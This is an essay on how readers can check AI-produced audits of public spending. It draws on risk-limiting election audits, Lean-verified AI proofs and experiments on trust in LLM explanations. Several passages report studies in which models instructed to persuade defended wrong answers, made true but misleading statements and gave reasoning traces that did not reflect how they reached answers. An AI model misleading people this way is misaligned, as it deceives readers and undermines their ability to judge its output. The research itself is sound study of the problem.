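Weighting by money can miss understated costs. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes, draws each item in proportion to the largest error it could hide, which works only if that error has a ceiling. An entry listed at $21 billion can overstate the truth by at most $21 billion. An entry listed at $35,000 could understate it by any amount, and weighted draws would almost never select it. So weighting by reported value suits a reader who suspects exaggerated savings, but not one who suspects that the government has hidden a cost.

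Money is also only one measure of importance. A reader with time for a single check should choose the claim that would change the verdict if it were false. In Delaware, that was the claim about planning estimates. But a producer can predict this choice and take care only with the headline claims. Checking a few random claims as well makes that strategy riskier.

### Dividing the work among readers

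Readers of a public report can divide the work of checking it. If 1,000 readers each check one random claim out of 200, the chance that a given claim gets checked is 1 − (199/200)^1000, or 99.3 per cent. With ten readers, it is 4.9 per cent. Even with 1,000 readers, one or two claims will probably go unchecked, and a 95 per cent chance of covering every claim takes about 1,650 readers. If someone assigns each reader a different claim, 200 readers are enough.

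Real readers don't choose claims at random. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 each check one of the ten claims in the summary, and the other 100 each check one of the remaining 190 at random. A claim in the body of the report then has only a 41 per cent chance of being checked. If checkers spot a false claim only half the time, 1,000 random checks still have about a 92 per cent chance of exposing it, but the checkers would also raise false alarms like those from Campbell County's counters.

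The bigger obstacles are that most readers may check nothing, and that those who do need somewhere to report what they find. If a thousand people each confirm one claim in private, each of them learns about only that claim. A public list of checked claims and their results would let everyone see what the others found, and which claims nobody has checked.

### Ballots, paper and dice

Election officials can use a risk-limiting audit to check a result without trusting the machine that produced it. The audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and continues until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong,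 whether because of a bug, a broken scanner or fraud. If the reported outcome is right, the audit cannot change it.

The version that checks the fewest ballots needs the machine's reading of every ballot. The margin *μ* is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. Misreading one ballot can distort the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine gives the winner a vote cast for the loser. So if the wrong candidate won, the machine misread at least a share *μ*/2 of the ballots. At a 2 per cent margin, that is 1 per cent of them. By the earlier formula, with *f* at 1 per cent, checking 299 ballots gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misreading.

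The published method asks for slightly more. It inflates the two-vote ceiling by a factor *γ* = 1.03905, because otherwise one two-vote misreading in the sample would force a full hand count even where the right candidate had won. The number of ballots, if people find no discrepancy, is then

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *μ*/2*γ*),

where *α* is the risk limit. With *α* at 5 per cent and *μ* at 2 per cent, this gives 310 ballots. A common approximation, 2*γ* ln(1/*α*)/*μ*, gives about 311. At a 10 per cent risk limit it becomes the rule that Lindeman and Stark recommend for pencil and paper, 4.8 divided by the margin, or 240 ballots. Each discrepancy adds to the work. In that last case, one ballot that overstated the lead by one vote would raise the sample to 310, and one that overstated it by two votes would add 350.

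The number of ballots an audit must check depends on the margin as a share of all ballots cast, so a large election needs hardly more checking than a small one with the same percentage margin. Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, of a US Senate race that James Talarico won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). A ballot-by-ballot comparison at a 5 per cent risk limit would need about 50 ballots for the Texas race and roughly 1,240 for the closest of the three Kansas races, which had a lead of 5,600 votes.

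A total takes much less work to check when the machine's records divide it into small parts. Georgia's 2022 audit compared whole batches of ballots, as Pennsylvania does, and people had to count more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculated that ONEAudit, his method for working with individual cards, would have needed about 1,300. Similarly, an AI-produced audit is far easier to check if it publishes its verdict on each contract, with the reason, than if it publishes only a total for the department.

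Auditors in Merced County, California, used the whole procedure in November 2011. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots, and Kai Wang, a doctoral student, wrote software to read the images. The auditors posted the software's readings online before drawing the sample, so anyone could confirm that nobody altered them afterwards. Four people then each contributed two digits to a starting number. A public formula turned that number into a list of 198 ballots, and any observer could recompute the list. People read those ballots by eye, and all 198 matched the posted readings.

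Nobody had to trust Wang's software, because if it had misread enough ballots to change the winner, the sample would very probably have shown it. The same would be true if a language model had read the images. His software and the official system named the same winners, so confirming his result also confirmed the official one.

The procedure also depends on somebody keeping the paper safe. Without good evidence that nobody added, removed or altered ballots, Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater". Officials also need a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box contains, and should compare its total with the number of votes in the result. The manifest guards against omission, because a box missing from it can never enter the sample. Public spending seldom has an equivalent list, so the first question about an AI audit is often how many contracts or payments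 exist in all.

The draw must also be unpredictable and visible. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) reports that ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream in November 2026 to produce a 20-digit number. When several people supply the randomness, one honest participant is enough to defeat an attempt to rig it. Citizens who never watch still benefit if they have reason to think somebody skeptical was watching.

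Ballots are easier to check than the VA's contracts because each one has little effect on the result, the largest possible error is known, and the question is whether the errors add up to enough to change the winner. If people agreed on what "unnecessary" means, a sample of contracts could test a claim about a total in the same way, such as that at least a tenth of the VA's contracts are unnecessary. But a contractor couldn't use the sample to learn whether the verdict on his own contract is right.

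### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is a case where a computer can check every step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, after giving it roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result, and that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the manuscripts.

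OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Each version contains definitions, the statement of the theorem, and a proof so detailed that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows those rules, whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote it, and however many attempts failed first. Someone who could never have found the proof, or even followed it, can run the check herself.

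When Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) appeared, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The other manuscripts still depend on human readers. On 7 October, within a day of the manuscripts' release, OpenAI revised fourteen of them and withdrew three others over a sign error in a proof, the kind of error Lean is designed to reject. The withdrawals reduced the total to the 719 in that title.

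Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the author claims in English. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is also provable, because it applies to nothing. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions and the statement and compare them with the famous problem that the result supposedly solves. The model itself translated the arguments for ten earlier results, published in August 2026, into Lean, according to a passage from OpenAI that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The statement is then also AI output that a person has to check, although it is usually much shorter than the proof.

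The computer also cannot show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. Calling a result new means claiming that it appears nowhere else in the mathematical literature. The August release also omitted the number of problems the model had failed to solve, as Willison (2026) noticed, and checking the ten proofs could not have revealed that number. In October, OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems attempted.

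Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other kinds of writing will follow mathematics and programming, and that documents will arrive with a checklist of properties, such as factual accuracy, logical consistency, novelty and readability, that several language models have confirmed. The comparison with Lean overstates the checklist's reliability, because Lean applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time, while a language model's tick beside "factual claims are accurate" is an opinion, though possibly a good one.

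Very little of a public audit could be formalized in Lean. Software can confirm the sums, and could confirm that each verdict follows from recorded facts and a written rule. But the rule, like the formal statement of a theorem, may not capture what people intended. A perfect check against Lavingia's prompt, for example, would have upheld the verdicts on the VA's internet contracts. A reader can compare the prompt with the VA's stated aim in a few minutes without access to the contracts, and the comparison is relevant to all 2,000 verdicts.

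## Why explanations persuade whether or not the verdict is right

Outsiders could compare Lavingia's prompt with the VA's aims only because he had put a version of it online. Most readers of an AI-produced audit get a verdict and a few sentences of reasons, such as that an internet contract was many layers removed from clinical care. Those reasons should help readers decide whether to believe the verdict. In recent experiments, written reasons mostly made people more willing to accept an AI's answer, but often they did so for wrong answers as well as right ones.

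### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If that text contains a contract, some instructions and the label "munchable", the model continues with the kind of reasons people usually give for such a label. Nothing in this procedure makes the model base those reasons on the calculation that led to the label. They may happen to match it, but a reader cannot tell by reading them.

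Newer "reasoning" models write a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against reading the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, even though the answer can depend on it. They cite several studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), as evidence that models do not always follow their own traces. Other work, some of it from Kambhampati's own group, found only a loose correlation between a correct trace and a correct answer. Users seldom see the trace anyway, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary, and summaries lose qualifications.

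An explanation can also be good in one respect and bad in another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness (how closely the explanation reflects the model's computation), plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals). The VA tool's reason for flagging internet service was plausible and quite possibly faithful, since the prompt told the model to count layers. But it had little utility for anyone who wanted to know whether a hospital can do without the internet.

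How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants. A tool might flag a contract because of a quirk in its wording, but write that the agency paid twice the list price. A citizen can look up the price, and if the claim is true, she has a good reason to object to the contract, whatever caused the verdict. But if a supplier suspects that the tool marks down small firms, the stated reasons cannot confirm or rule out his suspicion, because they will never mention his firm's size. Someone with access to the tool would have to change only the firm's size in the input and see whether the verdict changes.

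### Eight exam problems

Palod and his co-authors also ran an experiment that put people in roughly the position of a citizen reading an audit. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid study volunteers, and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants could follow the vocabulary but could seldom solve the problems. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. The participants judged which answers were right and earned 25 cents each time they were correct.

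Twenty-five people were randomly assigned to each of five groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with reasons for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
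|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided reasons | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Tossing a coin would have given 50 per cent accuracy, so nobody did very well. The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read one-sided reasons did accept more right and wrong answers alike. But people who read the full trace accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate as people who saw no explanation, and accepted right answers much more often. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a simple measure of how well people told them apart, was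 6 points with no explanation, 16 with one-sided reasons and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided reasons. Those last two groups also tied on overall accuracy.

The clearest advantage of the two-sided explanation is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers with it, but this could be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point difference from the group without an explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points. The true margin is probably larger, because eight judgements by one person are not independent. The results tables don't include significance tests.

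The paper's own measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It ranks the groups differently again, with the group that got no explanation doing worst. If each group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people without an explanation would accept 60 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47 per cent of the answers they accepted would be wrong. People given one-sided reasons would accept 74 and 58, which lowers the share to 44 per cent even though they accept four more wrong answers. But the introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation, which is the reverse of what the measure shows.

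The measure that matters depends on the harm. A citizen who might join a campaign against an innocent contractor should worry about the number of wrong verdicts she accepts. An editor who publishes every verdict he accepts may care more about the share of his stories that turn out to be false.

The experiment also used an AI that was wrong half the time, and the value of two-sided reasons depends on that error rate. Suppose a tool is right about 90 contracts out of 100, and readers accept right and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table. With one-sided reasons, they reject 4 of the 10 wrong verdicts and 23 of the 90 right ones. With two-sided reasons, they reject 5 of the wrong ones and 29 of the right ones, so they catch one more error but disbelieve about six more correct findings. This is only a rough guide, because acceptance rates would probably change with a better tool, but it suggests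 that objections are most useful next to verdicts that are quite likely to be wrong.

A single sentence against cancelling the VA's internet contracts, saying that clinics need a connection to open patient records, would have made the mistake obvious to readers who knew nothing about procurement. But when one model writes both sides, it works from the same records, so neither side can include a fact that the records leave out. Whether two different AI systems arguing against each other do better is a question about using one AI to check another.

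Participants were poor at recognising unfaithful explanations. The researchers had a different model, DeepSeek V3, write the one-sided explanations by arguing for R1's answers, so the reasons it gave cannot have been how R1 reached them. Participants still rated these explanations helpful for understanding how the AI got to its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the genuine traces.

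People's feeling that they had understood was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. R1 had probably written messier traces for problems it got wrong, so a confusing explanation can be a useful warning. A system that rewrites every explanation until it reads well would remove that warning.

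### What people learn from an adviser's record

A reader who cannot judge a single explanation might still learn over time which tools to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. During the first four conversations the adviser built up a record, for example by always arguing for the right answer or always for the wrong one. In the fifth it disagreed with the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

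The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most informative. About half of the students held conversations. The fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows the share who switched.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
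|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned it | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to discount the bad adviser. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, because the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. An adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded almost half of these students to abandon an answer they felt sure of.

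These students had good evidence that the adviser was reliable, and that evidence misled them the one time the adviser was wrong, so the 67 per cent should not be read as a success. People can learn from feedback how often to believe an adviser, which helps them over many questions, but they cannot learn from it which particular answer to reject.

The results looked worse when people were unsure of their own answer. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question on which the student had little confidence. Advisers that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of students, compared with 88 per cent for those that had been right half the time and 89 per cent for those that had always been wrong. When asked afterwards how often the adviser had said something incorrect, students gave the accurate adviser a better score than the others, but this difference had no visible effect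 on whether they followed the advice.

Trust started high and fell only when evidence came in, whereas the researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust an adviser more once it had proved itself. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had no track record, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it. Human advisers persuaded 50 per cent.

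The texts did contain errors that an informed reader could have found. Models made false statements in 94 per cent of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, against 7 per cent when they argued for the right one. Arguing for the truth gave a model a larger advantage when the listener already knew more. An analysis of all four experiments put this advantage at about 1 percentage point with people who were 50 per cent sure of their own answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90 per cent sure. Most citizens reading about a ministry's maintenance contracts are in the unsure group.

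A correct answer can also come with a wrong reason. One question was which is smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Even when GPT-5 argued for the right answer, it repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height at that scale as about 0.15 millimetres, nearly four times the correct figure. Readers who caught this mistake might well have rejected a true conclusion.

### Why audits rarely give feedback

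Jones and colleagues suspect that people rarely get prompt, clear feedback outside the laboratory. People mostly ask an AI about things they do not know, so they have trouble noticing its errors. The outcome may come much later or have many causes, or the question may never be settled.

All of this applies to audits. The VA's inspector general took sixteen months to show that the list sent to Congress was wrong, and by then most people who had heard the $120.9 billion figure had presumably stopped following the story. If a hospital has equipment trouble a year after a contract was cancelled, the cancellation is only one of many possible causes. Later events cannot settle whether a training programme was "wasteful", because people disagree about what counts as waste. A citizen also reads few audits by the same tool, whereas the students had five conversations with one adviser in a single sitting.

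The feedback that does reach the public is much more often about false alarms than about misses. A supplier who wrongly loses a contract has good reason to complain, and reporters may take up his case. When the tool overlooks a wasteful contract, nobody has a similar reason to complain.

Readers can get some feedback by checking citations. Someone who opens three and finds them all accurate has some evidence that the tool quotes accurately. She may then also more readily believe its classifications and its claims about causes, which she has not tested. The students in the 67 per cent group were in much the same position, except that their adviser had at least performed well on questions of the same kind.

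Even steady feedback does not always help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short table of facts whether a pupil would pass a course, or whether somebody's income was above a threshold. All saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some also got an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each of 20 decisions, all participants learned whether they had been right.

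Explanations did not change how accurate people were, but they made people follow the AI more often, and the increase was statistically clear for the neutral version. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy stayed flat because people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and in some groups the rise was larger for the wrong ones.

Marusich's participants probably learned less from feedback than the students did. People quickly notice when an adviser is always wrong, but it is harder to judge one that is right 70 per cent of the time. The explanations also gave people little to check. An explanation could mention a pupil's absences or study hours, but those facts were already in the table and could not show whether the pupil had passed.

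### How closely people read

All these experiments rest on the optimistic assumption that people read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 paid volunteers predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. They made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation telling the reader to pick the wrong option. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

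The researchers later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well by putting it in the easiest case, where everybody had already picked the right answer and the AI agreed with them. Across the whole study, people spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice. A resident who thinks the governor is wasteful will therefore give the least attention to the reasons for a verdict of waste.

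The format and length of the explanation also made a difference. Every explanation showed the same facts that had driven the AI's suggestion, but some participants saw them as coloured highlights in the table, some as a bar chart and some as a paragraph of text. People spent about four times as long on their final decision with the text as with no explanation, and their odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high.

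The extra time did not make inexperienced readers more discerning. When a suggestion contradicted their first choice and came with a text explanation, people with no previous experience of AI switched 76.7 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 73.3 per cent if it was wrong. For people with experience the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 per cent, so they were harder to mislead but also turned down about half of the good advice. Spillner's analysis is exploratory and these subgroups are small, so the exact figures matter less than the small gap between the first two.

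In the Jones study, reasons had an even plainer effect on confident people. In the third experiment, half of the students had a conversation with the adviser and half got only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, where the adviser was always wrong, the conversation persuaded 42 per cent of students and the message 17 per cent. A conversation includes social pressure as well as reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

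### The look of expertise

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. The answer was wrong for 30 of the questions.

In about 65 per cent of cases, participants said they had based their trust rating mainly on the explanation. In these cases, wrong answers averaged 4.53 out of 7 and right ones 4.59, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People who said they had relied on their own knowledge gave wrong answers an average of 4.47 and right answers 5.76. Knowledge therefore helped them recognise good answers but hardly lowered their trust in bad ones. The ratings are self-reported, and people who rate an answer 4.5 may not act on it.

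Trust stayed highest when explanations looked like ordinary expert writing. References and statistics raised trust more consistently than any other kind of evidence, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, by contrast, flattery was associated with successful persuasion and appeals to authority with unsuccessful persuasion. The two findings are compatible, because their models appealed to authority mostly when the listener already disagreed, and because people may enjoy a compliment in a chat that would look odd in a written explanation. Marusich's extremely persuasive wording also seems to have backfired, since people followed the AI less often and took longer to decide than they did after a neutral explanation.

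Audit reports are normally neutral in tone and full of figures and references. A propagandist who understood these conventions would follow them just as a conscientious auditor does, so readers cannot tell honest reports from misleading ones by their style.

Better models will give fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the wrong answer it was defending was wrong. Its successor, GPT-5, never did so in 702 conversations, in roughly a third of which it was defending a wrong answer. GPT-5 also made more statements that were true but misleading. The researchers had told both models to persuade, so the results don't show how often models mislead people unprompted. But they suggest that readers should not count on the flaws in a bad argument becoming obvious.

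### Explanations that make checking easier

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI to do better together than either would alone. To account for this, they propose that an explanation helps when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. On this view, a useful explanation lets the reader find out with less effort whether the answer is right, and it matters little whether she finds the explanation clear or learns how the model works. A filled-in sudoku grid does this, and so does a page number, but a paragraph about a contract's distance from patient care does not.

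Spillner's and Marusich's results fit this well. Spillner's volunteers improved from 65.5 per cent correct on their first choices to 72.3 per cent on their final ones, but this only brought them to about the level of the AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time. In Marusich's study, about 30 per cent of people beat the AI whether they saw a neutral explanation or none. Neither kind of explanation let people verify a prediction.

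The exam problems give a more direct test, because participants said beforehand how well they could handle each one. When participants thought they could solve a problem given time, 47.4 per cent of their judgements were correct with no explanation, 51.8 per cent with the summary, 61.7 per cent with the full trace and 64.0 per cent with the two-sided reasons. People who could follow the steps benefited from seeing them, and the summary, which left the steps out, helped much less.

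People who said they could not solve the problem at all also improved, from 46.7 per cent with no explanation to 58.9 per cent with the trace. This does not necessarily contradict Fok and Weld, because these readers may still have been able to verify some of the reasoning. Spotting a bad step can be easier than finding a solution. The groups are also small enough that chance could have contributed to the improvement.

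Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in the early conversations of their third experiment, among students who got no feedback and felt fairly sure of their answers. When the model disagreed with these students, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. The one-line messages, which gave students nothing to examine, persuaded them 25 per cent of the time when true and 32 per cent when false. The arguments did help these students to tell truth from falsehood, so explanations can inform as well as persuade if the reader knows enough to test them.

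Citizens often lack that knowledge, but they can use evidence instead. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with the help of an AI. The study varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right, and participants could easily open the evidence behind each answer. In every version, they used this evidence to test the AI's claims. They opened it less often when they also had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

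Checking when something looks wrong is a sensible habit, but it makes readers least likely to check a smooth explanation of a wrong verdict. Judging by Spillner's decision times, readers also check less when they agree. An audit that only links to its evidence therefore depends on readers becoming suspicious, which may not happen. Printing the relevant passage beside each claim would let even a trusting reader see it.

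In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as summarised by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The result for sources seems to conflict with Fan's finding that references raise trust in wrong answers. The most likely reason is that an invented reference makes an answer look as expert as a real one does, but a reader who looks up a reference can discover that the document says something else.

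Warren's participants also tried to work out how reliable the sources were, even though the study had deliberately left out the sources' names. This is easier with audits of public bodies, because readers usually know where the records come from and can ask whether the agency that supplied the evidence has an interest in the verdict.

Evidence chosen by the tool leaves out whatever the tool missed. Every budget line that Peixoto's program could have cited from the Apertura feed was genuine, and a reader who opened all of them would have become more confident in a total that was a fifth of the real one. Fok and Weld's test covers only the claims in an explanation, not the facts it leaves out.

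Requiring every verdict to quote the words in the record that support it would, however, help a lot against false claims. The VA tool's verdict on the ceiling lifts rested only on an assumption, so the tool would probably have had nothing to quote, and a text search would have caught any quotation it invented.

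## Whether readers gain understanding or only a verdict

A quoted passage can give a reader good reason to believe a verdict, but she may still be unable to explain why the verdict is right or to tell whether it would hold for the next contract.

### What understanding adds to a true belief

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a child whose house has burned down. His reliable father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now has a true belief about the cause and good reason to hold it, but no idea how wiring can start a fire. The Delaware reader who can only repeat "those are planning estimates" is in much the same position.

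In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in her own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons. She can also do this for similar cases where the facts differ slightly. For Hills, other people can tell you that something is true, and even why, but believing them does not by itself give you these abilities.

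The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge, so on her view the child knows too little about wiring. This dispute hardly matters for audits, because on either view a reader who has only the verdict and one sentence of reasons is missing something, and asking the reader a few questions can show what it is.

The four tests below use the inspector general's point that cancelling contracts worth $1.1 billion did not save the VA that amount. The first two draw on the abilities Hills describes. The other two check whether a reader can criticise the finding and retellings of it.

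| Test | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the finding | Why is $1.1 billion not the amount saved? | It includes money already paid and leaves out the cost of ending contracts early. |
| Apply it to a new case | An agency has paid $6 million on a $10 million contract. It cancels, and pays $1 million to get out. What did it save? | At most $3 million. |
| Spot a planted error | "After $10.6 million in settlements, the VA saved about $1.09 billion." What is wrong? | The writer forgot the money already paid. |
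| State the best objection | What could the VA fairly reply? | It did avoid some future payments, and the finding does not say how much they were worth. |

A reader who remembers only that the figure was misleading fails all four tests. A reader who has memorised the explanation passes the first, so that test is weak on its own. The planted-error test must also include some sound passages, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything would pass it.

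### Believing true claims

The best-known evidence in favour of chatbots comes from trials that measured belief. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports these trials, which were run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the main trial, 1,147 people in the UK rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again.

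On the topics people researched, belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount among chatbot users as among searchers. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and searchers took 19.8. In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users or to persuade them, and beliefs changed no differently than with the ordinary version.

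The abstract's phrase "to the same extent" is a little stronger than the statistics allow. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only about a thirteenth of the effect of doing research at all, but the uncertainty interval ran from about a third of that effect in favour of search to half of it in favour of chatbots. The paper presents as reassuring that this interval "fully encloses" a band of differences too small to matter. But to show that a difference is negligible, the interval normally has to fit inside the band. So the trial found no sign that chatbots are worse, but it could have missed a moderate difference.

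Participants in the trial did not have to explain anything. A participant whose agreement with a true statement rose from 4 to 6 may have understood the issue better, or may have just read one confident sentence. The UK AI Security Institute's own summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, also cautions that the sessions were short and that models change with each release.

In two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey (*AI chatbots and political learning*) similarly found that ChatGPT and Google users learned about equally well. But ChatGPT users better understood the material they researched, which supports the optimistic view.

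*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) reports another experiment, which tested people in the United States and India before and after they discussed topics such as unemployment and air quality with a chatbot. It measured knowledge and confidence separately, so it could detect people who became more confident without becoming better informed. The paper's subtitle, "Engagement and Efficacy Matter More Than Explanations", gives the conclusion. If that is right, a written explanation will do little for a reader who skims it.

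### Explaining and arguing

The best-known evidence against readers gaining understanding comes from experiments in which people wrote about what they had learned. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, summarises seven studies that she and Jin Ho Yun, both marketing professors, ran with more than 10,000 participants. In most of the studies, people learned about a practical topic, such as growing vegetables, from either a language model or ordinary search results, then wrote advice to a friend. Those who had used the model put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and less factual.

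In a further test, 1,501 readers rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found advice from the language-model group less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a second experiment in which all 1,979 participants got the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. The summary still led to poorer advice, so the difference was not simply due to the model giving people fewer facts. Melumad thinks people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine the material themselves.

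Writing advice comes fairly close to the first test, but it also measures effort. Hedrih points out that participants got the same payment however good their advice was, so the people who read summaries may have understood enough and stopped typing sooner. Originality is also a poor measure for audits, since a hundred readers who understood the VA finding should write nearly the same explanation. The drop in factual content is more worrying.

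In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) tested for the same weakness. They randomly assigned 194 people to research old controversies, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, and then explained their own position. The researchers counted the new arguments and scored each explanation from 0 to 4 for coherence and the number of perspectives it mentioned. They had predicted that the chatbot group would do worse on both measures, but found no significant difference on either.

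Of these studies, this one comes closest to asking for the best objection, but it is small. If the groups were about equal in size, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also had to change their measure of learning after collecting the data, because most people did not repeat the arguments they had already listed.

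The choice of topic may explain part of the disagreement. Most adults have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so any tool can remind them. But someone who has never grown vegetables has to learn the subject from scratch. Someone reading an audit of hospital maintenance contracts is probably more like the new gardener.

### Applying what one has learned

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026), 96 college students researched a task and then attempted a new one with a similar structure. A third of them used only an AI system, a third only web search, and a third both. All were told to verify what they found, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

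The AI-only students finished fastest, trusted their tool most and cross-checked less. The students with both tools scored highest on the new task and looked longest at the evidence, spending 27.9 per cent of their viewing time on it. Across all students, those who cross-checked more did better, while trust in the tool made no detectable difference.

Stronger students may check more, so the link does not prove that checking helped. The students also kept their tools during the new task, so the result shows what a student can do with AI and a search engine together. The researchers do not treat it as evidence of lasting ability. This limit is unimportant for many purposes, because a citizen who reads next year's audit will presumably still have a chatbot, but it matters when the chatbot is wrong.

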